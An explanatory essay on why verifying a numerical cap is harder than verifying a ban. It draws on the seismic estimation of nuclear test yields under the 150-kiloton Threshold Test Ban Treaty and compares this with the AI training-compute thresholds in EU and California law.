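# Why verifying a numerical cap demands more than verifying a ban: nuclear yields and AI training compute

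## What a ban and a cap each ask of a verifier

An agreement can ban an activity at any size, or it can set a cap, or threshold, that allows the activity up to a stated number and forbids it above that. Either rule requires verification, which is how the parties confirm that the others comply and catch them if they don't. Governments have tried both kinds of rule on nuclear weapon tests. Since 2023 they have also been writing numbers into their rules for artificial intelligence (AI), based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

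Suppose a state sets off a nuclear device of about 150 kilotons deep underground. An explosion's yield is the energy it releases, and a kiloton (kt) is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. A yield of 150 kt is roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. An explosion of that size sends detectable waves over the whole surface of the Earth, as the National Academies noted in the *Introduction* to their 1997 study of test-ban monitoring, and analysts can locate and identify it with little difficulty. Those recordings would show that the state had broken a promise not to test at all, but not whether it had broken a promise to stay at or below 150 kt, because a legal test of 140 kt and an illegal one of 170 kt both leave unmistakable traces around the world. The waves from 150 kt are about 50 times as large as those from 1 kt. Assuming that wave size grows with yield at a steady rate between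 those two points, a 170 kt explosion would make waves only about 16 percent larger than a 140 kt one, and a difference in the rock could easily hide that.

### Detection, identification, estimation

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, divides verification into tasks that later writers have kept. Detection means noticing and locating an event, identification means establishing what it was, and estimation means measuring how large it was.

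The hard part of detecting a seismic event is picking it out of the background noise, because seismometers are sensitive enough to register wind, ocean waves and rush-hour traffic. By the 1980s seismologists were very good at this. An array of instruments in Norway recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise.

Analysts identified nuclear tests by ruling out other seismic events. More than 90 percent of the seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep for a nuclear test or in a place where nobody could plausibly have held one. For the rest, analysts used the seismic waves to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes equally in all directions on the walls of its cavity and sends out mostly compressional waves, while an earthquake produces shear waves all along the fault as two blocks of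 crust slip past each other. Quarry and mining blasts are harder to rule out because they are also explosions, but blasts between 1 and 10 kt happened less than once a year.

To estimate yield, the third task, the analyst measures the size of one particular wave on the recording and corrects it for distance and for conditions at the station. The result is a seismic magnitude, which is on a logarithmic scale. A formula then converts magnitude into kilotons. That formula has to be derived from explosions of known yield, which the other two tasks largely don't need.

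Verifying a ban requires detection and identification, and verifying a cap also requires estimation. In *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the late 1980s, seismologists at Columbia University wrote that, for the 150 kt limit, the first two steps were "easy" and the third was "remarkably contentious".

Part of the reason is that the third task has a different kind of answer. Whether an event was a nuclear explosion has a yes-or-no answer, even if the analyst is unsure of it, while a yield is reported as a best estimate with a factor of uncertainty. Multiplying and dividing the estimate by that factor gives a range that contains the true value 95 times in 100. A state may also test right up to a cap without violating it, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected about half of all tests at exactly 150 kt to be measured as slightly above the limit.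 False alarms under a ban come from mistakes about what an event was, but under a cap the verifier can get everything else right and still estimate a compliant state's yield to be over the limit.

How sure the verifier has to be cannot be determined with instruments. The same study treated verification as partly political, because a person who expects a treaty to bring large benefits and a small violation to do little harm will accept weaker evidence than one who expects the reverse.

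### The treaties

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions by location. It forbids them in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, whatever their yield, but allows underground testing.

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapon tests at 150 kt. Both states regarded themselves as bound by it, but the US Senate withheld its consent for years, at least partly because of doubts that anyone could measure Soviet explosions well enough. Ratification came on 11 December 1990, after joint experiments in which each side's experts assessed the other's methods of measuring yield, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same 150 kt cap to each peaceful nuclear explosion, such as one for excavation,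 and capped the combined yield of a salvo at 1,500 kt.

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, whatever its size, place or purpose. It has never entered into force.

### Counting operations

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists largely of numerical weights, which training adjusts by processing large amounts of data. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. The legal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the operations spent on a task to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the equivalent of the car's speed.

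Developers train large models on clusters, which are sets of AI chips linked to work on one task. A training run on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need 10^7 seconds at full speed, about 116 days, to reach a total of 10^26 operations. A cluster ten times as large would get there in under 12 days. A verifier therefore can't work out a run's total from the size of the cluster alone.

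There is also no agreed standard for what to count in the total, according to the same article. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, and leave out trial runs and later refinements. The EU's rules also count fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, and the generation of artificial training data. Two honest people could therefore give different figures for the same model. An explosion is over in an instant, so there is much less room to dispute where it begins and ends.

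The same three tasks apply to AI training. Detection means noticing that a cluster is running, identification means establishing that it is training a model, and estimation means counting the operations. Verifying a ban on all training on a given cluster would require the first two, while verifying a cap of 10^26 operations per run would also require the third. Identification is complicated by the fact that AI chips also do inference, the work of answering users' requests, which for a widely used model can eventually take several orders of magnitude more computation than training did.

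### The numbers now in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, which ended when President Trump revoked the order. Two others are in force in December 2026.

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so classifies it as posing systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. That threshold was still in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, days before the rules became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) had reported for the news service MLex that tens of models would pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

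California's threshold is ten times higher: *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, and the National Law Review advises companies to determine for themselves whether it covers them. California passed more AI laws during the year, but those the law firm WilmerHale puts first in *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) concern audits, data brokers and children's safety, not this threshold.

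Neither figure limits how much compute a developer may use. In California, a developer that passes 10^26 operations may continue, but it must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois have also passed laws centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold this way, as "a filter and a trigger" for closer scrutiny.

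This makes the existing laws weak evidence about caps. A developer that can't tell whether its total is just under or just over 10^26 can file the paperwork to be safe. Under a cap, paperwork would not resolve the doubt for the developer or for the authority that had to decide whether to accuse it.

Ceilings are under discussion, though. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations, not yet law, that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The same month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies commit to common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing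 the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

Kaplan's article also prompted debate about compute on the forum LessWrong. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN cited the article's statement that Anthropic's frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and took this as bad news for any international agreement that relies on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released that year and doesn't rule out that the largest used more. Either way, the worry is about where to set the cap, since a verifier could measure training compute perfectly and still be enforcing the wrong limit.

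### What a number can limit

The 150 kt limit applies to the size of each individual explosion, so the verifier can ignore small ones. A network that missed every explosion below 10 kt would lose no information relevant to the treaty.

When a cap applies to a running total, missing a single event can mean missing a violation. The salvo rule of 1976 allows a total of 1,500 kt, which ten explosions of 150 kt reach exactly. A verifier who overlooks one of eleven such explosions therefore misses a violation, even though each explosion was legal on its own. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a similar limit for AI, on the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, the share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. To check that share, a verifier needs to know how much computing the company did in total over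 the period, as well as how much went to the restricted use.

A cap can instead limit capacity, such as the number of chips in a cluster. An inspector can count equipment even when it is idle, without knowing how it has been used. But a capacity limit restricts only the rate of computation. A cluster that can perform 10^18 operations a second would complete about 3 × 10^25 in a year of continuous use, and would pass 10^26 in a little over three years.

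A cap on training compute looks more like the salvo rule than the 150 kt limit. Although people speak of a training run as one act, like a nuclear test, its size is a total that builds up over weeks. Under California's definition, that total keeps growing whenever the developer trains the model further.

A cap on the yield of nuclear tests requires the verifier to measure explosions as well as detect and identify them, but it makes detection and identification easier than a ban does. Under the 150 kt limit, the verifier had to detect and identify only large explosions. A complete ban covers even the smallest, and the National Academies judged it "far more difficult" to monitor than the earlier treaties. So the usual claim that a cap demands everything a ban does, plus measurement, isn't literally true even for nuclear tests. Whether a cap demands more overall depends on the measure used,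 such as the number of steps, the precision of the measurement, the access to the other side's territory or the sensitivity of the instruments. The answer may also be different for training compute than for nuclear yields.

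## How measurement error changes the task

Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the formula for converting a magnitude into kilotons as M = A + B log Y, plus a correction for the test site, where M is the magnitude, Y is the yield, and A and B are constants. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, an error in the magnitude multiplies or divides the estimated yield by some factor instead of adding or subtracting a fixed number of kilotons. If B were 0.8, a magnitude 0.1 too high would make the estimate a third too large, and one 0.24 too high would double it.

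Magnitude readings tend to scatter around the true value in a bell curve. Converted to kilotons, they follow a log-normal distribution, which is lopsided, with a long tail on the high side. A yield estimate of at least twice the true value is then as likely as one of half the true value or less, so seismologists state their accuracy as a factor rather than as plus or minus a number of kilotons.

In the 1980s the US government put its factor of uncertainty for Soviet tests at 2. With that factor, 95 percent of readings of a 150 kt test fall between 75 and 300 kt. The range sounds hopelessly wide, but most readings are nowhere near its ends, and half of them fall between about 118 and 190 kt. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated such ranges, in kilotons, for an explosion that reads as 150 kt:

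| Confidence level | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 75–300 | 100–225 | 115–195 |
| 80 percent | 96–236 | 116–195 | 126–179 |
| 50 percent | 118–191 | 130–173 | 138–164 |

Almost the same range appears three times in the table, once for each factor, at three different confidence levels. Quoting a range without its confidence level can therefore make a poor method look good, or a good one look poor. The official factor of 2 referred to the 90 percent confidence level in 1974, but to the stricter 95 percent level by the 1980s. On a log-normal curve, a factor of 2 at the 90 percent level is equivalent to about 2.3 at the 95 percent level, although the Office of Technology Assessment put it at about 2.5.

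### Readings at the limit

Some tests at exactly 150 kt will be measured as far over the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment considered a state that carries out 20 tests, all at 150 kt, while the verifier's factor of uncertainty is 2. The chance that at least one of them is measured at 225 kt or more is 92 percent. A verifier who looked at that measurement alone would conclude that the state had exceeded the cap by half, though it had complied every time. Under a ban such an error does no harm, because a 150 kt explosion is a violation whether it is measured at 75 or 300 kt.

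### The testimony of 1987

At the Senate's hearings on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in January and February 1987, Robert Barker, who led the US negotiations on test limits, testified for the Defense Department that seismic methods were uncertain by a factor of about 2. He said a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have, "with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons" or as low as 75.

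The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading because it implied that the Soviet Union could almost certainly test at twice the limit and still appear to comply. The 95 percent applies to the whole range from 75 to 300 kt. Of the other 5 percent of readings, half are too high and half are too low, so a 300 kt explosion has only about 1 chance in 40 of reading as 150 kt or less. The chance that two such explosions would both read that low is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000. The study concluded that nobody should treat a range of uncertainty as a range in which a state can cheat safely.

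Barker and his critics were partly answering different questions. Barker asked what yield might lie behind a reading of 150 kt, while his critics asked what reading a 300 kt test would give. Knowing the method's accuracy is enough to answer the critics' question. Barker's also depends on how likely the Soviet Union was to test at 300 kt, which seismology can't establish. A senator who already suspected cheating and one who didn't could accept the same factor of 2 and still draw different conclusions from the same reading.

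The odds of 1 in 40 also understate the cheater's chances. As the study acknowledged, an illegal test only has to read low enough to pass for a legal test measured with error, and that reading can be above 150 kt. Suppose the verifier knows that a series of legal tests will probably produce a reading of 225 kt, and so makes no accusation below that figure. A single 300 kt test would then escape about one time in five. Three in a row would all escape a little less than one time in 100, so a state that wants to test repeatedly would still probably be caught.

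A cheater also risks having a test measured as larger than it was. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan suggested at one of the hearings that a state aiming for 300 kt could show up on American seismographs at 450. Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, agreed that it "could very well look 450 or 500". Van der Vink and Paine add that a 300 kt test is as likely to be measured above 600 kt as below 150.

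They also report that the Nixon and Ford administrations had found a factor of 2 acceptable. Those officials reasoned that sustained testing above the limit would be detected, and that a single inaccurately measured test would give the Soviet Union little military advantage. In the 1980s, Defense Department witnesses objected that violations of 300 to 450 kt had become militarily significant, and that the treaty couldn't prevent at least an occasional one. The statistics are compatible with that objection, because a single violation is much harder to detect than a series.

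Van der Vink and Paine shouldn't count as independent support for the reply to Barker. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But anyone can check the 1-in-40 figure against the definition of the factor.

### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

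The longer odds, for two and three tests, depend on the kind of error the verifier makes. Random error varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next, while systematic error, or bias, shifts all measurements the same way. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the two to measuring a day's temperature with many thermometers. The readings will differ a little from place to place, but if every thermometer has the same wrong zero, the average will be wrong however many there are.

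The 1965 American test Longshot, in Alaska, shows how large a bias can be. Its announced yield was 80 kt. Van der Vink and Paine recount that analysts got 300 kt when they put its magnitude into the formula they had derived from explosions in Nevada. The hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the Alaskan site does, so the Nevada formula would overestimate the yield of any explosion there. The same problem affected estimates of Soviet yields. A verifier who assumed the wrong utilization for a developer's AI chips would also misjudge the compute used in every training run in the same direction.

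A state can't exploit random error, because it can't know before a test which way the error will go. It can exploit a bias, but only if the verifier underestimates its yields and the state knows or guesses this. If the verifier's estimates average two-thirds of the true yield, the state can test at up to 225 kt and appear, on average, to be within the 150 kt limit. A state that knows its own yields and can compare them with foreign estimates may not find such a bias very hard to discover.

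This distinction weakens the study's own arithmetic. Multiplying 1 in 40 by itself is correct only when errors on different tests are independent, as random errors are. Yet according to the study, most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests near 150 kt was systematic, and analysts had widened their figure for random error to cover it. At the Nevada Test Site, the random error in yields estimated from P waves, the compressional waves that arrive first, was a factor of 1.45. If the random error for the Soviet site was the same, and bias made up the rest of the factor of 2, a rough calculation puts the chance of three 300 kt tests in a row all reading as 150 kt or less at about 1 in 200.

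That is still far from Barker's "95 percent probability", but it is also far from 1 in 64,000. Neither figure is very reliable as a precise number. According to the study, the bell curve fits reality only roughly near the middle and almost certainly fits badly in the tails, where such rare errors lie.

### Calibration

Verifiers can reduce bias through calibration, which means trying the method on events of known size. For a test site, this requires explosions whose yields the verifier knows or can measure independently. The verifier records them at the same stations that will monitor later tests, then compares each later test with them. The local rock affects the waves from both in similar ways, so the comparison removes most of the bias. The Office of Technology Assessment expected calibration to make concern about bias "minimal" and to leave mainly random error. It cautioned that a calibration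 may hold only for a limited area around the shot, so a large or geologically varied test site needs several.

In *Statistical Analysis of Yield Calibration Curves at NTS*, Garbin (1989) examined how this works in practice, using data from the stations that Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, ran around the Nevada Test Site. Garbin states scatter at the one-sigma level, a range that holds only about two-thirds of readings, so the factors look smaller than those in the treaty debate. The factor started at about 1.7 in an earlier analysis of 21 explosions and fell toward 1.3 as Garbin added calibration events. At the 95 percent level, that is a drop from about 2.8 to 1.7.

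The 1989 study used 253 explosions. When Garbin treated the whole test site, some 2,500 square kilometers of varied geology, as a single region, the one-sigma factor was 1.55. Within individual areas of 60 to 70 square kilometers, it ranged from 1.26 to 1.47. For explosions between 80 and 250 kt, it was 1.21 across the whole site, or about 1.45 at the 95 percent level. Below 20 kt, it rose to 1.66. These figures somewhat understate the error because Garbin left out any explosion that the calibration curves misjudged by more than a factor of 4.

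Sandia's routine estimates were even more accurate, with a one-sigma factor of about 1.16. Its analysts had records of enough past explosions to compare most new tests with earlier ones of similar size and depth that took place less than a kilometer away. Garbin thought such detailed records would probably not be available for a foreign test site. A verifier of a cap may therefore understand the method but lack the data from past tests that makes it accurate.

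Garbin was studying precision (how closely the readings agree with each other), not accuracy (whether they are right). A calibration based on false yields could still be very precise. If a state sets off 150 kt and declares it as 100 kt, the verifier's new formula will give two-thirds of the true yield for every later explosion, and a 225 kt test will appear to be at the 150 kt limit. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty called for an exchange of calibration data but originally gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other declared. The Office suggested checking them with a measurement at the test site, such as CORRTEX, the US method for which the government claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3.

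### Combining methods

Random error calls for a different remedy, which is to measure more than once. An explosion produces several kinds of seismic wave, and each can supply its own estimate of the yield. If the errors in those estimates are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the average will be better than any one of them. Van der Vink and Paine give the rule:

F = exp(ln K / √Z)

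Here K is each method's factor of uncertainty, Z is the number of methods, and F is the factor of uncertainty for their average. If each method has a factor of 2, averaging two methods lowers it to 1.6 and averaging three lowers it to 1.5. Each added method helps less, and reaching 1.3 would take seven independent methods.

The rule assumes that all the methods are equally good. When they aren't, the analyst gives more weight to the better ones, and 1/(ln F)² becomes the sum of 1/(ln K)² over all the methods. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, tried this with Nevada explosions. The three methods had factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13, and the combined estimate had a factor of 1.33, as the formula predicts for independent errors.

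Soviet data gave a less encouraging result. *Multivariate Seismic Calibration for the Novaya Zemlya Test Site* (Fisk, Gray and McCartor, 1992) compared four kinds of magnitude with 18 of the yields that a Soviet official had supplied for explosions at Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic test site. The errors were far from independent, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.95, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The best single magnitude had an average factor of 1.54, and all four together did worse, at 2.01. With a second set of magnitudes, from Soviet stations, the best single one had a factor of 1.45, and no combination improved on it.

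Correlation of this kind removes most of the benefit of combining methods. If two methods each have a factor-of-2 uncertainty, their average has an uncertainty of a factor of 1.6 if their errors are independent, about 1.8 if the correlation is 0.38, and 1.98 if it is 0.95. We should expect some correlation because all the waves come from the same explosion in the same rock. If the rock absorbs an unusually large share of the energy, several estimates may be too low together.

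The Novaya Zemlya result doesn't refute the Nevada one. Fisk and colleagues had few explosions, nearly all of similar size, and their calculation widens the range for each additional magnitude that has to be calibrated from so few events. Some of their magnitudes came from closely related parts of the same signal. They also read the yields off a bar graph that Soviet scientists had told them was of questionable accuracy. Still, a verifier who wants to improve an estimate by combining methods has to show that the errors are independent, which again requires explosions of known yield.

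### Small violations

A state that tests at 170 kt is much harder to catch than the imaginary cheater considered so far, which tested at twice the limit. With an uncertainty factor of 2, more than a third of tests at 170 kt would be measured at 150 kt or less, and the rest would look like the high readings that legal tests at the limit produce. Fisk and colleagues describe a formal test of compliance in which the verifier finds a violation only if the whole range of uncertainty lies above the limit. With a factor of 2 at the 95 percent level, a single explosion would have to be measured at more than 300 kt to count as a violation.

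Catching a smaller excess requires looking at many tests together, and the Office of Technology Assessment recommended judging Soviet compliance by the entire pattern of testing. The rule for combining methods also works for averaging tests, if Z stands for the number of tests. Suppose that a state tests at 170 kt every time. After 31 tests, the factor for the average has fallen from 2 to about 1.13, which is just small enough for an average reading of 170 kt to rule out a true average of 150 kt. If the factor for a single test were 1.3, five tests would be enough.

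Both counts hold only if calibration has already removed the bias, because averaging doesn't reduce an error that every reading shares, and only if the state keeps testing. A state that tested once at 170 kt and then stopped would almost certainly get away with it under the cap, however many stations recorded the explosion. Under a ban, analysts would need to identify only one explosion as nuclear to establish a violation, without calibrating its size or waiting for a second test.

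## Estimating Soviet yields from a distance

The United States and the Soviet Union began to observe the 150 kt limit in the spring of 1976 but did not ratify it until 1990. In between, American analysts had to estimate the yields of Soviet tests almost entirely from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. They had no trouble detecting the tests. The array in Norway picked up one 600 times smaller than the limit. But people argued for more than ten years about a correction of a few tenths of a magnitude unit, because the legality of the largest Soviet tests depended on it.

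### From a wave to a yield

An analyst usually starts with the P wave. On each station's recording, the analyst finds the largest swing in the first few seconds, measures how far the ground moved from peak to trough, and notes how long one cycle of the wave lasted. Van der Vink and Paine give the formula for the magnitude as

m = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the ground's movement in nanometers (billionths of a meter), T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for the way the wave changes with distance. Suppose the ground moved 100 nanometers, one cycle lasted a second, and C was 3.7. The logarithm of 100 is 2, so the magnitude is 5.7.

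Other stations will give different figures for the same explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment put the typical scatter at 0.3 to 0.4 units, partly because the ground beneath some stations amplifies the waves. Once analysts identify and correct for stations that read high or low, the scatter falls to between 0.1 and 0.15 units, and averaging many stations reduces it further.

The second step converts the average magnitude into the yield Y with the formula M = A + B log Y, plus the correction for the test site (A here is no longer the movement of the ground). The US government kept its values for the constants A and B secret, but seismologists have published others. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, quote a formula from 1981 for the Nevada Test Site and one from 1992 for Balapan, part of the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

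Nevada: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Balapan: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A magnitude of 5.7 means about 158 kt by the Nevada formula but about 46 kt by the Balapan formula. The same reading could come from a test slightly over the limit or from one at less than a third of it, depending on the test site.

American analysts of the 1970s and 1980s, who didn't have the Balapan formula, derived their own from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. They had to infer from indirect evidence how much Kazakhstan differed from those sites.

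### Hot rock and cold rock

The rock beneath Nevada is hot, and possibly partly molten, because the region is geologically young and tectonic motion is still deforming it. The main Soviet site stands on old, cold, stable rock, which transmits P waves strongly, so an explosion there produces a larger seismic signal at distant stations than an equal one in Nevada. The French site in the Sahara seems to have hot rock beneath it too, so the French data would not have exposed the problem.

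The Nevada formula overestimated the yield of Longshot, a 1965 test in Alaska, almost fourfold, which is an error of about 0.46 magnitude units at the published Nevada slope. From then on, American seismologists knew that they needed a correction for other sites, but they couldn't assume that the Alaskan figure applied to Kazakhstan.

For Kazakhstan, the most useful evidence came from surface waves. These travel along the outside of the Earth and largely bypass the mantle, so their size depends much less on its temperature. When seismologists compared explosions with equal surface-wave magnitudes, they found that P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 units lower for Nevada than for the Soviet Union. Surface waves can also mislead, because an explosion sometimes releases stress stored in the rock, which adds earthquake-like waves. Analysts could usually recognize this contamination by the sideways-shaking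 waves that came with it.

Other approaches gave smaller figures. According to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, comparisons of stations in the western United States with stations in the east, where the deep rock resembles Kazakhstan's, put the difference at about 0.1 to 0.3. The chapter credits Otto Nuttli's 1986 work with settling most of the argument. Nuttli used the Lg wave, which the Earth's crust traps and guides. In Nevada, Lg magnitudes were 0.31 units higher than P-wave magnitudes, while at the Soviet site the two differed by only 0.04. These results implied a bias of about 0.35 between the sites.

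A bias of 0.35 may sound small. On the recording it means waves about 2.2 times as large. In kilotons the effect is larger still, because the slope B is less than 1: with the Nevada slope of 0.81, the estimate comes out too high by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.81), or 2.7. With the Balapan slope of 0.75 the factor is 2.9. If the true bias is 0.35 and the slope is 0.81, a perfectly legal Soviet test of 150 kt will appear as follows:

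| Correction that the analyst subtracts | Apparent yield of a 150 kt test |
|---|---|
| None | 406 kt |
| 0.175 (half the bias) | 247 kt |
| 0.25 | 199 kt |
| 0.35 (the whole bias) | 150 kt |
| 0.45 | 113 kt |

Too large a correction, by contrast, could hide real violations. In the last row, an analyst who subtracted 0.1 too much from the magnitude would estimate a 199 kt test at 150 kt.

### What the treaty provided, and why it came late

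Calibration shots could have replaced most of this indirect reasoning, and the 1974 treaty provided for them. Under the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the two states would exchange the boundaries and geology of each "geophysically distinct" area within their test sites, along with the boundaries of the sites themselves. For each area, they would also give the yield, date, time, depth and position of two explosions, which had to be as close to 150 kt as possible and no smaller than 15 kt. Because the states also agreed to test weapons only at the designated sites, a calibration would remain useful for later tests.

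The negotiators also allowed for accidents. Nobody can predict the yield of a new weapon exactly, so a state that aims just below the limit may overshoot it. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces an understanding that the two sides discussed in 1974 and 1976. It tolerated one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year, and people in the field called it the "whoops" clause. The clause was sensible, but it made verification harder. If a test produced a reading of 165 kt, an analyst had to decide whether the reading was right, and a government then had to determine whether the breach was deliberate and how many others had occurred that year.

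The two states did not exchange the data until June 1988, because the exchange depended on ratification. The Ford administration held the treaty back to wait for its companion on peaceful explosions. The treaty "would have been incomplete" without it, according to the administration's summary, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. President Carter preferred to negotiate a complete ban and withdrew both treaties from the Senate. His administration worried that senators might attach conditions to ratification that would make a complete ban harder to reach. The Reagan administration wanted stronger verification before ratifying.

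The problem was partly circular, because the Senate's doubts about measurement held up ratification, and without ratification seismologists did not get the data that would have improved the measurements. Ratification in 1976 might not have ended the argument, since the original treaty gave neither side a way to check the other's declared yields. But it would have given seismologists data to test their correction against.

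### The accusations

Right after the limit took effect, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the US seismic network for monitoring tests, reported several Soviet yields well above 150 kt. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge.

According to van der Vink and Paine, the center's scientific review panel agreed unanimously in 1977 that its method needed a bias correction. The panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. That was defensible for an intelligence service, which would rather overestimate a threat than miss one, but it was a poor basis for accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. If the full bias was 0.35, a Soviet test exactly at the limit would have looked like one of nearly 250 kt even after the correction.

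The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) says instead that the Carter White House ordered the new method, which cut the estimates in half, to avoid confronting Moscow. The two accounts also disagree on the size of the change. Halving the estimates would take a correction of about 0.24 magnitude units, which is closer to two-thirds of the bias than to half. Even with that correction, a legal test at the limit would have been estimated at about 200 kt.

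Heritage, a conservative think tank, opposed the treaty on military grounds and would have opposed it even with perfect verification. But its best argument relied on comparing Soviet tests at the same site, which works whatever the bias is, because the waves pass through the same rock and the bias affects them all alike. By that comparison, Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those from 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests had been near the 150 kt limit, the later ones were near 300 kt. For the later ones to be legal, the Soviet Union would have had to spend almost three years testing at less than half the limit, which Heritage thought very unlikely given the Soviet record on other agreements.

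Heritage added that the Soviet Union had deployed new missiles with megaton-range warheads in the late 1970s, and probably would not have done so without tests well above 150 kt. It counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared to be substantially over the limit, but conceded that nobody could prove a violation "in a purely scientific manner".

The Reagan administration came to much the same view. In a March 1987 report to Congress, it found that a number of Soviet tests constituted "a likely violation" of the treaty.

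### The seismologists' answer

Seismologists agreed that the tests had grown. The Office of Technology Assessment also found a marked rise in the size of the largest explosions in Kazakhstan, but it questioned the assumption that the Soviet Union had been testing right up to the limit beforehand. A similar pattern had appeared at the same site in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

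The argument from the new missiles is weaker than it looks. The limit did not apply until the end of March 1976, so both states had almost two years after signing to test at any yield. The United States used the time to test warheads at roughly two to seven times the limit. The director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the Senate in 1987 that his laboratory normally assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. If so, the Soviet Union could have collected its data for megaton warheads before the limit applied, and a lull in large tests afterwards would not be surprising.

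None of this shows how large the later tests were. For that, seismologists had to put a number on the bias. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and colleagues used 0.35 to recalculate the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986:

| Date of test | From P waves only | With surface waves where available |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 kt | 149 kt |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 kt | 150 kt |
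| 27 December 1981 | 176 kt | 161 kt |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 kt | 158 kt |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 kt | 140 kt |
| 27 October 1984 | 140 kt | 140 kt |

The averages are 153 and 150 kt, as one would expect from a state that tested up to the limit and stopped there. But these estimates depend on the bias correction. With a bias of 0.25 instead of 0.35, all six tests would exceed 185 kt and average about 200 kt. The second column provides little independent confirmation, because only two of the tests had surface-wave readings and Sykes's group had chosen 0.35 to make the two kinds of wave agree.

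The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kt when it used a bias somewhat below 0.35. It noted that the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. The American results are a good reason not to treat a high estimate as proof of cheating, but they don't help determine the bias, because estimates of Nevada tests need no correction for Nevada's rock.

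Statisticians at Livermore had studied the entire distribution of Soviet yields, and Milo Nordyke reported their conclusion to the Senate in February 1987. They found that the Soviet Union was observing some limit, and that the best estimate of the limit was consistent with 150 kt. The evidence that a limit existed is stronger than the evidence for its exact value, because a cluster among a state's largest tests shows up whatever bias correction the analyst applies, while the estimated yield of that cluster depends on the correction.

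There was also a political argument that the Soviet Union had complied. By 1988 it had agreed to let Americans measure an explosion at its test site. A good calibration would improve estimates of past tests as well as future ones, so if the Soviet Union had been cheating for a decade, it would have been helping to expose its own violations.

*Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) put the conclusion most bluntly: the failure to account for geology had produced "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating". Ten years earlier, Jack Evernden, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, had written a report on the bias, commissioned for the government's own arms control agency. But the critics were not entirely independent of each other. Sykes and Paul Richards, the co-author of the 1996 history, both sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's study.

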